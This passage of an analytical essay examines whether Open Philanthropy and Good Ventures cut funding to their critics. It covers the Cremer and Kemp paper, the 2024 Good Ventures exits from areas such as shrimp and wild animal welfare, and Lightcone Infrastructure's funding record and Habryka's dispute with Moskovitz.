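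Many commenters thought the paper was weak, which matters here because weak work is an ordinary reason to refuse a grant. A commenter called Rubi complained that Cremer and Kemp had tried to cover too much, made claims without arguing for them, and skipped obvious replies. Rubi's main example was differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had written that it was unclear why this would work better than a ban, and Rubi doubted that more than twenty reviewers had failed to offer a reason. Cremer answered that the paper was closer to a research agenda, a list of questions the field had not settled, and that answering every objection would have made it even longer.

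Some of the evidence does look thin. Cremer and Kemp credited a 1976 treaty with curtailing research on weather control. A commenter who checked their source found that it also described serious technical obstacles, which might have curtailed the research even without a treaty. Cremer and Kemp also wrote that democracies make war less likely, but the theory they relied on is only that democracies are less likely to fight each other.

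Others thought the paper was unfair to Bostrom. He had discussed universal surveillance as a possible response if a certain hypothesis about technology were true, said he wasn't sure it was, and spent some time on the dangers. Cremer replied that what mattered was how readers would take the idea, which he had published in a policy journal with a box of policy implications and then promoted to the general public.

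A more sympathetic commenter, who also recommends grants, doubted that the unusual values made much practical difference. A person could have no interest in digital minds, want eight billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and care about future people only 1% as much as present ones. If people live for eighty years, that future contains ten trillion lives. One percent of that is still more than twelve times the number of people alive today, so this person would also put a lot of effort into preventing extinction. This is a good objection to the claim that the field's priorities depend on techno-utopian values, but it doesn't address the complaint about who gets to decide.

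Rubi also argued that it is a terrible sign for a field if people lose funding for criticizing the dominant view, but entirely reasonable if they lose it for criticizing that view badly. Rubi later clarified that this paper was well within acceptable limits and shouldn't cost anyone funding. Other commenters objected that people, presumably including funders, are poor at telling a bad argument from one they dislike. Poor work is the best reason to refuse a grant but also the easiest excuse, so when a critic loses funding, outsiders struggle to tell whether the funder objected to the quality of the work or to the criticism itself.

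Émile Torres, by then one of longtermism's harshest public critics, had worked with Kemp on a very early draft, which is another possible reason for the hostility. When this came out, one commenter said that not disclosing it was extremely deceptive. Cremer replied that she and Kemp had stopped working with Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and that the paper had changed completely since then. She also said that the people whose reactions she described in the post hadn't known about the early draft. If so, it can't explain their warnings.

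### What happened afterward

Kemp was still at CSER in March 2023, according to the author list of Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023), *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*. Cremer wrote in the discussion under her post that people in effective altruism had so far been kind to her, and that she thought they had become more aware of self-censorship.

Cremer continued her criticism by drawing up a list of structural reforms for the movement, with comments from Kemp. She also met MacAskill. By her account, neither he nor his team showed any interest in following up, even after she emailed more concrete steps and offered to help.

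In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, Cremer (2023) told the story to a wider audience in *How effective altruists ignored risk*. She recalled that by 2021 she and Kemp thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense", and that they had hoped their paper would make room for other approaches. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the paper in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, keeping its central argument about unrepresentative values.

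FHI had already closed in April 2024, after a long dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty. The faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, the year before the paper came out. Any drop in Open Philanthropy's support for FHI after 2021 would therefore have an obvious explanation unrelated to Cremer.

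## The 2024 exits: grantees who lost funding whether or not they had criticized

In June 2024, two months after FHI closed, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work. Some of the grantees it dropped had no known public quarrel with it or Open Philanthropy, so grantees could lose funding even if they had kept quiet.

### What the donors announced

Good Ventures wrote that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It wasn't closing any whole program, but for the time being it would not expand into new causes by default. Its explanation was that it had added too many areas too quickly, and that each one took more of its leaders' time than they had planned for. It wanted to concentrate on strategies that its leaders felt "more bought in" on. It apologized to the grantees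 and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work. (Those two statements sit awkwardly together, since a donor who isn't bought in on an area has presumably formed some opinion of its value.)

The sums were small for Good Ventures. Growth figures Coefficient Giving published later imply it gave very roughly $600 million in 2024, so the exits probably came to at most about $30 million a year.

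Alexander Berger shared the news on the EA Forum on behalf of Open Philanthropy. He apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and for his organization's part in not foreseeing it. He also warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety. Even outside the abandoned areas, staff would now need a stronger case before recommending any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention.

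Good Ventures and Berger both said that the donors, not the grantmakers, had made this decision. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, Berger answered that staff would differ over how damaging the new constraints were. Oliver Habryka replied that staff would no longer be able to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial", a concession that is more believable because it was awkward for a chief executive to make about his main donor. After talking to people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leaders, an anonymous commenter suspected that some of those leaders also wanted to drop the areas. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was still open to funding them if another donor appeared.

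If Berger is right, any retaliation in the 2024 exits would have come from the donors, but most of the earlier criticism, including MIRI's, was aimed at the grantmakers.

### Which areas were affected

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy never published a list of the areas they were exiting. Berger's post named only one area, research on whether digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that might be conscious) deserve moral consideration. He described it as a new area that staff had wanted to explore, so it wasn't strictly an exit.

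Other grantees and commenters identified most of the remaining areas, many of them in a 2024 forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* In October 2025 Berger revealed two more areas by announcing that Good Ventures had become more open to them.

| Area | Who identified it | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | The funder, June 2024 | Good Ventures would not fund a new area that staff had wanted to explore |
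| Right-of-center AI policy | The funder, October 2025, after a grantee's complaint | Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range" of it |
| Macrostrategy and futurism (research on humanity's long-run course) | The funder, October 2025 | Good Ventures would now consider more of it |
| Wild animal welfare | Grantees | Wild Animal Initiative and Rethink Priorities reported losses |
| Farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects | Grantees | Rethink Priorities, the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Arthropoda Foundation reported losses |
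| Rationality community building | A grantee | Habryka reported that his organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, had been cut off |
| Programs for high-school students | A grantee | Leaf reported a new Open Philanthropy policy, which may have been a separate decision |
| Gene editing | One commenter | No details |

Commenters in the thread disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy would fund right-of-center groups. Habryka had claimed that it didn't want to fund anyone even close to right of center, and a commenter called Zach replied "This is false" without elaborating. Someone else pointed to past grants to the American Conservative Union for criminal justice work and to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, for immigration work. Open Philanthropy had therefore funded such groups before, but the American Conservative Union grant dates from 2021, well before the exits.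 Berger's later phrase, "a wider range", suggests that Good Ventures had been willing to pay for some right-of-center AI policy work and had ruled out the rest.

Berger said that the farm animal budget was not changing and that money from the abandoned animal work would go to other farm animal work, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the exits.

### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities, founded in 2018, is a research organization that advises charities and donors on subjects ranging from malaria to AI. In 2024 it had 61 permanent staff and spent about $10.3 million, a quarter of it on animal welfare. It mentions no dispute with Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures when describing the funding it lost.

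Rethink Priorities said that Open Philanthropy had supported most of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. The funder's grant records give some idea of the sums. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Research* reproduces the record of a two-year grant of $468,004 from September 2022 for research on animal sentience, especially in poorly understood species. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Field-Building* lists another grant, of $268,684 in February 2023, to bring more researchers into animal welfare science. Grantable's *Rethink Priorities* lists $180,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund for insect welfare policy in 2024.

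Those were grants it received, and it didn't say publicly how much more it would have received without the exits. It also thought it had lost "significant funding" for work on digital sentience, though the person who reported this called the estimate speculative.

The Navigation Fund, another grantmaker, agreed to support the insect work through 2026. Nobody made a similar commitment for shrimp or wild animals. In late 2024 Rethink Priorities was trying to raise $920,000 to keep its animal team at nine people and hold at least a year of funding. A year later it expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate projects through the end of 2026, all from gifts and grants earmarked for them.

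The animal team seems to have kept most of its budget, which went from about $2.6 million in 2024, a quarter of the total, to about $2.4 million in 2025. The 2025 figure combines the $1.6 million estimate for the team with its proportional share of central operating costs, which the 2025 accounts list separately and the 2024 breakdown apparently doesn't.

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy kept funding most of what it had funded before. It maintained its level of support for the core farmed animal work, which excluded invertebrates and wild animals. In December 2024 it recommended $42,054 for a conference on fish welfare, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Fish Welfare Conference*. In March 2025 it recommended up to $1.5 million over three years for the global health team, according to Longterm Wiki, and offered to match up to $400,000 in donations to that team through 2027.

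So the funding cutoff split one department, separating its work on fish from its work on shrimp. That split makes much more sense if Good Ventures objected to particular subjects, or at least didn't want to be responsible for them. A donor who wanted to punish Rethink Priorities would hardly have left the rest of its funding alone and then added $1.5 million.

### Other grantees who lost money

The wild animal cuts hit Wild Animal Initiative harder. The group funds and conducts research on wild animal welfare, and Open Philanthropy had been giving it about $2 million a year, roughly half its budget. Wild Animal Initiative had expected that support to continue at about the same level or slightly higher. Several people told the group that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective and that Good Ventures' board had simply decided to focus on fewer causes.

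Open Philanthropy honored its existing grant of $6 million, which covered the three years to June 30, 2026, but said it would make no more grants. It decided this about two years before the money ran out, a rare case in which outsiders know the timing of the funder's decision.

The Shrimp Welfare Project depended on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its funding. Its grant ran through 2025, and the Navigation Fund agreed to cover 2026. The Navigation Fund also filled Wild Animal Initiative's funding gap through 2026. The Arthropoda Foundation, set up to help fund insect scientists whom Open Philanthropy had supported, had replaced only part of the money when it replied to the forum thread. Leaf, which runs programs for teenagers, hadn't found a new funder.

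One commenter under Berger's post compared the exits to mass layoffs, for which American law requires more notice because so many people start looking for similar work at once. When a funder leaves a field, all of its grantees there approach the same few remaining donors. A grantee that loses funding this way may therefore have more trouble replacing it than one dropped because the funder disliked its work.

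### The partial reversal in October 2025

On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, case by case. Berger didn't consider this a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors who could fund what Good Ventures wouldn't. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) had already described a major change of direction as Good Ventures approached its intended level of spending.

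He didn't mention wild animals, farmed invertebrates, rationality community building or programs for high-school students. The phrase "a couple other smaller areas" could include some of these, but it would have given shrimp charities little reassurance.

Other funders have been more visible in digital minds since the exits. Longview Philanthropy's *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a consortium with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures to fund research fellowships, career changes and applied projects. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* called this the first large-scale request for proposals in the field, and reported that Good Ventures "appears now open" to funding such work. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited another round of applications, which closed in July 2026. It is unclear whether Good Ventures has paid for any of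 this.

Slightly more is known about futurism. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving said it could support some of the big-picture AI strategy work at outside research organizations, including Forethought and METR. Wild animal groups are still looking for money. In August 2026, Rethink Priorities reported that five organizations in the field, including itself, could together use another $3.16 million to $8.23 million in 2027. That estimate includes ambitious new plans as well as existing work, so it overstates the funding gap that Good Ventures left.

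The rationality community's position is less clear. Berger's update hadn't reopened funding for community building, but Moskovitz's 2026 gift to MIRI suggests that he did not refuse everyone connected with the community. However, MIRI's public advocacy differs from community building.

### What an uncritical grantee's loss can prove

The shrimp and wild animal charities' losses make a critic's loss in the same round less suspicious, but they don't rule out retaliation. Suppose a donor is fed up with one outspoken charity and stops funding its entire field. Nine quiet charities lose their grants too, and the donor can truthfully say it treated all ten alike. The nine losses would count against retaliation only if the donor had chosen the field for some other reason. Outsiders can't check this for 2024, because Good Ventures published neither a list of areas nor its reasons for choosing each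 one. Moskovitz did write that he had looked for areas combining low conviction with the "highest pain potential", which presumably includes criticism from grantees.

The animal charities are therefore good evidence about the animal exits but much weaker evidence about the others. Good Ventures could have left insect welfare because Moskovitz wasn't convinced by it, but left rationality community building because he was tired of the people involved.

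The friendly tone of the grantees' accounts is also weak evidence, since Rethink Priorities and Wild Animal Initiative were both still relying on Open Philanthropy for money. Only a few organizations replied to the forum thread.

Whether a grantee kept funding for its other projects is more revealing. Rethink Priorities lost support for particular subjects and kept its funding for the rest. If a critic had also lost support for work that Good Ventures still funded at other organizations, Good Ventures' choice of subjects could not fully explain the loss.

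## Lightcone Infrastructure: the criticism and the funding record

Among the grantees that lost money in the 2024 exits, Lightcone Infrastructure had the longest public record of criticizing Open Philanthropy. It is a Berkeley nonprofit that runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a companion site for technical research) and Lighthaven (a conference venue of about 30,000 square feet). Habryka wrote in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021) that he founded the team in 2017 to revive LessWrong, because he thought the failing website was holding the rationality community back. Lightcone also wrote the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to combine its evaluators' judgments.

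In October 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong, and in June 2024 Good Ventures ruled out funding LessWrong as well. Habryka had criticized AI companies and effective altruism before the first cut, but he made his harshest remarks about the funder after the second.

### The grants up to 2022

Open Philanthropy's funding began with a $300,000 grant in April 2020, listed in Good Ventures' *LessWrong* (2020). It later recommended another $460,000, and in September 2022 it recommended two grants totaling $4.5 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* lists LessWrong and the Lightcone offices as examples of the work these grants would support. The offices were a shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, and they cost over $100,000 a month in rent, food and drink.

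Lightcone was growing fast at the time. Its three big funders were Open Philanthropy, SFF and FTX's foundation. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, lent Lightcone the money to buy a run-down Berkeley hotel for $16.5 million. Lightcone began a renovation that cost at least $6 million, and the hotel became Lighthaven. FTX's foundation never gave money specifically for the venue, but it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively.

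### What Habryka and Pace wrote before the cuts

On January 26, 2023, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told the people using the offices that the space would close in March. Both explained their reasons in the office's internal chat, then published the messages that March as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka included a list of worries he had written in October 2022, about a month after the $4.5 million award and the month before FTX collapsed.

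Through its offices, Lightcone helped the AI safety field grow without being very selective about which parts it helped. Habryka had thought this was worthwhile because he believed the field and the effective altruism movement were roughly on track. By 2023 he thought they might well be making things worse, in which case the offices were too.

Much of his argument was about AI companies. He criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method safety researchers had helped develop that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Habryka thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, drawn in a great deal of investment and perhaps started a race between Microsoft and Google. He also feared it would make models look safe before they were, so that people would stop taking the problem seriously.

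Habryka pointed out that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he would feel better about a world without any of the three. He described Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of research on making AI more capable, gaining influence, and then behaving more carefully than its rivals. He didn't think this was bound to fail, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. He wanted the AI safety community to try to delay AI development, even if that meant conflict with the companies.

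He was hard on the researchers too. He thought a substantial fraction of them were mainly trying to make the field look respectable, and that much of their work was suspiciously hard to tell apart from ordinary AI development. Influential people had also asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts that he considered innocuous, including some arguing that OpenAI didn't take safety very seriously. He named none of these people and didn't connect them to any funder. (He admitted that some of his gloom might just be the alienation of someone watching his social circle turn professional.)

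Pace wrote that some of the projects getting the most resources, such as FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic, weren't built on the values he cared about, while several that were, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, had closed or gone without support. He also wrote that funders affected whom Lightcone admitted to its offices. One consideration was a person's standing in the movement, and Lightcone counted major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX as a sign of good standing. This consideration had dominated many of his decisions over the previous year, and he thought it was letting in more and more people who had done no great work.

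That remark about admissions is the closest the messages come to criticizing Open Philanthropy by name. But Open Philanthropy had made the 2022 grants under a program for growing the community working on global catastrophic risks, and Habryka now worried that much of this growth, including his own work, was "net-negative for the world". He was disputing the premise of the program that funded him, so the post counts as public, though rather indirect, criticism of the funder's strategy.

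Habryka was blunter in the discussion that followed, where he accused William MacAskill of repeatedly sacrificing integrity and the health of the movement for popularity and prestige. One commenter found this shockingly unprofessional. Habryka replied that he was a professional and talked this way. After speaking to MacAskill, he withdrew some of the details but stood by most of what he had said.

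In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* (June 2023), Habryka appealed to the public for $3 million to $6 million. He said Open Philanthropy was Lightcone's largest funder and that he was still trying to raise money from it. In the discussion, he wrote that FTX and his experiences in effective altruism had made him want LessWrong and the new campus to have a separate culture that bad actors would find harder to exploit.

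### October 2023: support for LessWrong only

Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) dates the next award, $2.96 million over two years, to October 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), $2.59 million of this was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did.

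Staff had therefore decided to drop the other work by October 2023, about eight months before Good Ventures announced its exits. Habryka later wrote that they told him out of the blue, after six months of delays, without ever asking how much money he wanted. In a comment apparently from mid-2024, he said he had requested the funding about 14 months earlier. He was still expecting to tell staff more about his plans when he heard the decision, so they probably made it in the summer or early autumn of 2023.

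Open Philanthropy's support fell by about a third, from an average of $2.25 million a year to $1.48 million. But seven months after Habryka and Pace published their criticism on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy was still paying enough to cover roughly the whole cost of running the site. Habryka had put that cost at about $1.2 million over the previous year, and the new award provided nearly $1.3 million a year for LessWrong and the exploratory work together.

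The reduction affected projects such as Lighthaven and Lightspeed Grants, a program Lightcone ran to help more donors fund this kind of work. Some of it might have happened anyway, because Lightcone had already decided to close the offices that the 2022 award helped pay for.

### June 2024: no more money from Good Ventures

After the June 2024 announcement, Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendations to fund Lightcone. According to Habryka, the ban covered organizations that did almost any "rationality community building", even if it was a small part of their work and there was a strong case for funding them on other grounds.

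Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, wrote that the exit came before staff had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, and that he wasn't sure what they would have decided. Lightcone's loss of funding for LessWrong was therefore not the result of a negative staff review of the site.

The October 2023 award nominally covered two years, so it might have lasted until autumn 2025. But by the end of November 2024 Lightcone had only about $200,000 in the bank, which suggests it had already received and spent most of the money.

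### How much of the decline came from FTX

In Lightcone Infrastructure's November 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that Lightcone's annual spending had fallen from $8 million to $3 million. Good Ventures was not responsible for the whole reduction. Lightcone made most of it in 2023, before the June 2024 exits, and its earlier spending included large temporary costs. In a mid-2023 breakdown, Habryka put the past year's renovation costs at $6.25 million and the offices and associated housing at $2.25 million. The offices had closed by then, and the hotel renovation was a one-time expense.

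Habryka made an extremely rough estimate of how much income Lightcone lost because of each funder, assuming that its three big funders each supplied a third of the money in 2022. FTX's third disappeared when the company collapsed, and Good Ventures' third went with the exits. SFF was still giving, but half of its third would now go toward the cost of settling with FTX. By this estimate, Lightcone lost half of its old funding from those sources because of FTX and a third because of Good Ventures, which left it with a sixth.

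FTX's bankruptcy estate sought to recover the grants that FTX's foundation had made to Lightcone. In June 2023 Habryka thought the estate might demand up to $4 million, though he believed Lightcone morally owed about $1.5 million. Lightcone eventually returned around half of the grant money and spent the equivalent of another 15% on legal fees. Tallinn and an associated organization provided $1.7 million toward the settlement as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn would withhold half of whatever SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

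SFF probably could not have replaced Good Ventures' funding even without the FTX debt. About half of its evaluators usually have to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they are friends with the staff, which further reduces what Lightcone gets.

### Surviving on donations

Individual donors kept Lightcone going in 2023. The cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

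In November 2024 Habryka asked for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months. His argument to donors was unusual: Lightcone's old funders still thought it was a bargain, but most of them could no longer pay for it. He supported this with two surveys in which Open Philanthropy had asked people doing promising work what had helped them get there. From the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. (The points gave more weight to respondents whose work Open Philanthropy expected to matter more.)

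In the 2023 survey, about 40 people listed LessWrong, excluding Yudkowsky's writing, among their most important influences, and about 15 listed Lightcone's other work. Habryka calculated that Lightcone received slightly more mentions per dollar spent than 80,000 Hours, though he called this "an abuse of numbers". Rose thought the general method made sense but stressed that it was rough. People who had benefited were more likely to answer the survey, and another dollar for LessWrong might achieve much less than the average dollar had. Still, the results make it hard to believe that Open Philanthropy thought LessWrong was a failure. They are also consistent with its 2023 decision to keep funding the website and drop the rest.

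The 2024 appeal worked. A year later, Lightcone Infrastructure reported spending $3.1 million more in 2025 than it earned, almost exactly what donors had given. About $1.7 million of this went to LessWrong and other projects, and $400,000 covered the gap between Lighthaven's costs and its $3.2 million in revenue. The remaining $1 million was a mortgage interest payment postponed from 2024.

Without that payment, Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026, and in December 2025 Habryka set out to raise $3 million. If the total came to less than $1.4 million and nobody had promised more, he expected to shut Lightcone down, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere safe for LessWrong's content. Some readers weren't persuaded, including Mikhail Samin, who recommended against donating because he thought Habryka put personal conflicts above shared goals and that LessWrong could run on much less money.

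The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offered to add 12.5% to gifts to Lightcone of up to $2.6 million, or $325,000 at most. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes such matching pledges as new that year and gives example rates of 50%, 100% and 300%, so Lightcone's rate was low by comparison. It is unclear whether that rate already accounted for the money Tallinn was holding back.

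By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 toward a goal of $2 million. That was only about $57,000 above the level at which Habryka had expected to shut Lightcone down. SFF's match would add roughly $180,000, and Lightcone may have received other gifts that the page didn't count. It was still short of what Habryka said it needed to keep operating at the same level.

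### The sharper statements after the cuts

After the June 2024 announcement, Habryka told Moskovitz on the EA Forum that the combined grantmaking of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". This went well beyond the 2023 post, in which he had criticized the whole field and included himself in the blame.

In the November 2024 fundraiser, he wrote that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything that might unacceptably damage Moskovitz's reputation. He made the same complaint at length in a 2025 podcast. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, he claimed that a grant's risk to Moskovitz's reputation now had to be obviously low, not just low.

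In December 2025 he criticized the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of Open Philanthropy's biggest AI grantees. He put its funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures at around $100 million and said he would trade everything it had published for the attention that *AI 2027* had received. That scenario had cost about $750,000, including Lightcone's work on the website. He credited the center with useful work on the semiconductor supply chain, and measuring by attention favors *AI 2027*, which he had helped to publicize. Still, he was attacking the funder's judgment directly, which the 2023 post had mostly not done.

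### Which criticism came early enough

| Date | Money | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $300,000 for LessWrong, with $460,000 to follow | |
| September 2022 | $4.5 million over two years | |
| October 2022 | | Habryka writes his list of worries but doesn't yet publish it |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses | |
| January 2023 | | Habryka and Pace explain the office closure in internal messages |
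| March 2023 | The offices close | Habryka and Pace publish the messages |
| June 2023 | Habryka seeks $3–6 million and is still asking Open Philanthropy for money | Habryka says he wants a culture separate from effective altruism |
| October 2023 | $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects; a $370,000 exit grant for everything else | |
| June 2024 | Good Ventures rules out further grants | After the announcement, Habryka calls the funders' combined grantmaking harmful |
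| November 2024 | Habryka seeks $3 million, which donors provide over the next year | Habryka says Open Philanthropy is protecting Moskovitz's reputation |
| 2025 | | Habryka repeats the complaint on a podcast |
| October 2025 | Good Ventures reopens some areas but doesn't mention rationality community building | |
| December 2025 | Habryka seeks $2–3 million | Habryka attacks the value of a major Open Philanthropy grantee |
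| June 2026 | The fundraising page shows $1.46 million | |

The March 2023 post could have influenced the October 2023 cut, since it appeared around the time Habryka was asking for more money. Open Philanthropy staff may have known what he thought earlier, because more than a hundred people had regular access to the offices and he had explained his views there in January. But the cut would be an odd response to the post, because Open Philanthropy kept funding the website that published it and dropped projects such as the conference venue.

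The same post was also early enough to have influenced the June 2024 cut, as were Habryka's remarks about MacAskill. His statement that the funders were doing harm was not, because he made it after the announcement. Nor was anything he wrote in the two fundraisers or said on the podcast. Anyone who thinks Moskovitz cut Lightcone off in 2024 for its public criticism has to rely on the earlier and milder material, or on other public remarks from before June 2024. (Moskovitz might also have reacted to something Habryka told him privately, or to other people in the rationality community.)

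Losing the funding may have encouraged the harsher criticism. While Lightcone was applying to Open Philanthropy, Habryka had reason to be careful about what he said about it. After June 2024 he had much less to lose, and he needed to explain to new donors why the old ones had left.

The later statements could still help explain why the funding never resumed. When Good Ventures reopened some of the areas it had abandoned in October 2025, Habryka had been publicly criticizing its grantmaking for more than a year.

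## Why Lightcone lost its funding: the competing explanations

In June 2024 Habryka and Moskovitz argued at length about why Moskovitz had dropped Lightcone, in the comments under Berger's forum post about the Good Ventures announcement. Habryka thought Moskovitz had shut out a whole community, largely to protect his own reputation. Moskovitz thought that explanation was much too narrow. He said he had limited time and energy, didn't believe strongly enough in some of the work, and felt responsible for whatever his money supported. Neither of them claimed that Lightcone had lost its funding because Habryka criticized its funders.

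Moskovitz later deleted his account, so the forum now shows his comments as anonymous, as it does some other people's. An old copy of his profile identifies several of his comments, and replies that address him by name or quote him identify most of the rest.

### The argument about reputation

The argument began when a reader complained that "limited capacity" sounded like a euphemism. The reader asked why, if Good Ventures didn't believe in the areas it was leaving, it didn't say so.

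In reply, Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't think the work was valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also suspected that they had strong opinions about anything that might hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might have downsides for them.

Moskovitz disagreed with the first part, saying he generally thought all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second part basically right, but said the downsides affected effective altruism as a whole as well as him and his wife. For example, he worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

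He later retracted this answer because he felt everyone had misunderstood it. He had read Habryka's phrase about weirdness as covering more than reputation, but then decided Habryka had meant only reputation. Habryka replied that he had also meant it broadly, so they disagreed less on this point than either made it sound.

Moskovitz gave two examples of the burdens he meant. One was his anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work, which he accepted because he believed in the work. The other was insect welfare. He had thought about it for a long time and still wasn't convinced that it deserved attention that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. He said he had deferred to other people's judgment for years as areas like this accumulated, "until it became too much."

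Another of his examples was really about reputation. A commenter suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent grantmaker and then disclaim responsibility for its choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him critics would never accept the excuse. He said many people in San Francisco disliked him for supposedly supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for. The only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin. Someone with that experience would understandably not feel protected by having Open Philanthropy between him and a grantee.

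Habryka thought Moskovitz was bad at predicting what would damage the movement. He argued that the strange topics had attracted many of its best people and helped bring in donors such as Buterin, McCaleb and Tallinn. Moskovitz doubted that those donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's support for such work.

Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press over the previous year had been about FTX and AI risk, and that the areas Good Ventures was dropping had attracted very little. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would remain, but said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations.

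That commenter's observation counts against the simplest version of Habryka's theory. A donor who cared only about his image would hardly stop funding shrimp welfare but keep funding the work that newspapers attacked most. His choices make more sense if Moskovitz was willing to take criticism for causes he strongly believed in, such as AI safety, but had lost patience with taking it for anything else.

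### The blacklist, and whose judgment to trust

Habryka mainly objected to Good Ventures presenting the change as narrowing its focus. He had received an email about it and heard more secondhand, and he thought "blacklist" was a better description. As he understood it, Good Ventures had ruled out certain methods, associations and conclusions, even for people pursuing its own goals. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still wanted to fund, but Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend a grant to Lightcone.

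Moskovitz took this as an accusation of lying. He replied that if the rationality community wanted "carte blanche" over its spending, it should find funders who believed more sincerely in how it practiced its ideals. He particularly disliked what rationalists call decoupling, or judging an idea separately from the person who holds it and their other beliefs. He thought it had become a "purity test", with the community welcoming people with extreme opinions as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. He also suggested that Habryka might treat the loss of funding as evidence about how his ideas came across, instead of concluding that the people who disliked them were wrong.

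Habryka denied wanting carte blanche. He wanted Good Ventures to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, and argued that if the community was as flawed as Moskovitz thought, the flaws would show up in its results. He also disputed the description of the community, which he thought was extremely selective about whom it respected in the long run. He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone's work was useful, or to evaluate it himself if he had the time.

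Moskovitz's answer is the best available evidence about why Lightcone lost its funding. He said he didn't have time to know everyone in the community, and had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust people by default. He had first tried to deal with the problem case by case, but his impressions when a grant was made had poorly predicted how it would turn out. He also said he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough. So he had used "broad strokes", knowing that he would miss some worthwhile projects. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even though supporting it seemed to do more good than harm on average.

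Habryka found this summary reasonable. He said he had never meant to accuse anyone of lying, though he still thought the announcement should have made the blacklist clearer. By then they agreed about most of what had happened. Good Ventures had excluded a community as a whole, and an organization inside it couldn't earn an exception by doing good work. They still disagreed about whether a donor should exclude groups this way.

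Habryka's other claim, that Open Philanthropy's staff would have kept funding much of what Good Ventures had ruled out, has weaker support in Lightcone's case. The best evidence comes from Moskovitz, who told Habryka that many people at Open Philanthropy agreed with Habryka rather than Moskovitz and wanted to keep working with Habryka. This was awkward for the donor to admit, which makes it more believable. But people can like Habryka and want to work with him without wanting to fund all his projects.

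In the same discussion, Habryka complained that staff had discouraged him for years from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants. During his last funding request, he got the strong impression that they considered both a waste of time and money, though he conceded that it wasn't crazy for them to think Tallinn was better placed to pay for that work. Staff had dropped everything except LessWrong and some new projects in 2023, and Rose didn't know whether they would have renewed even that. Habryka can reasonably say that the donor overrode staff who still saw value in LessWrong, but the evidence doesn't show that staff rated all of Lightcone's work highly.

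### Responsibility for a platform

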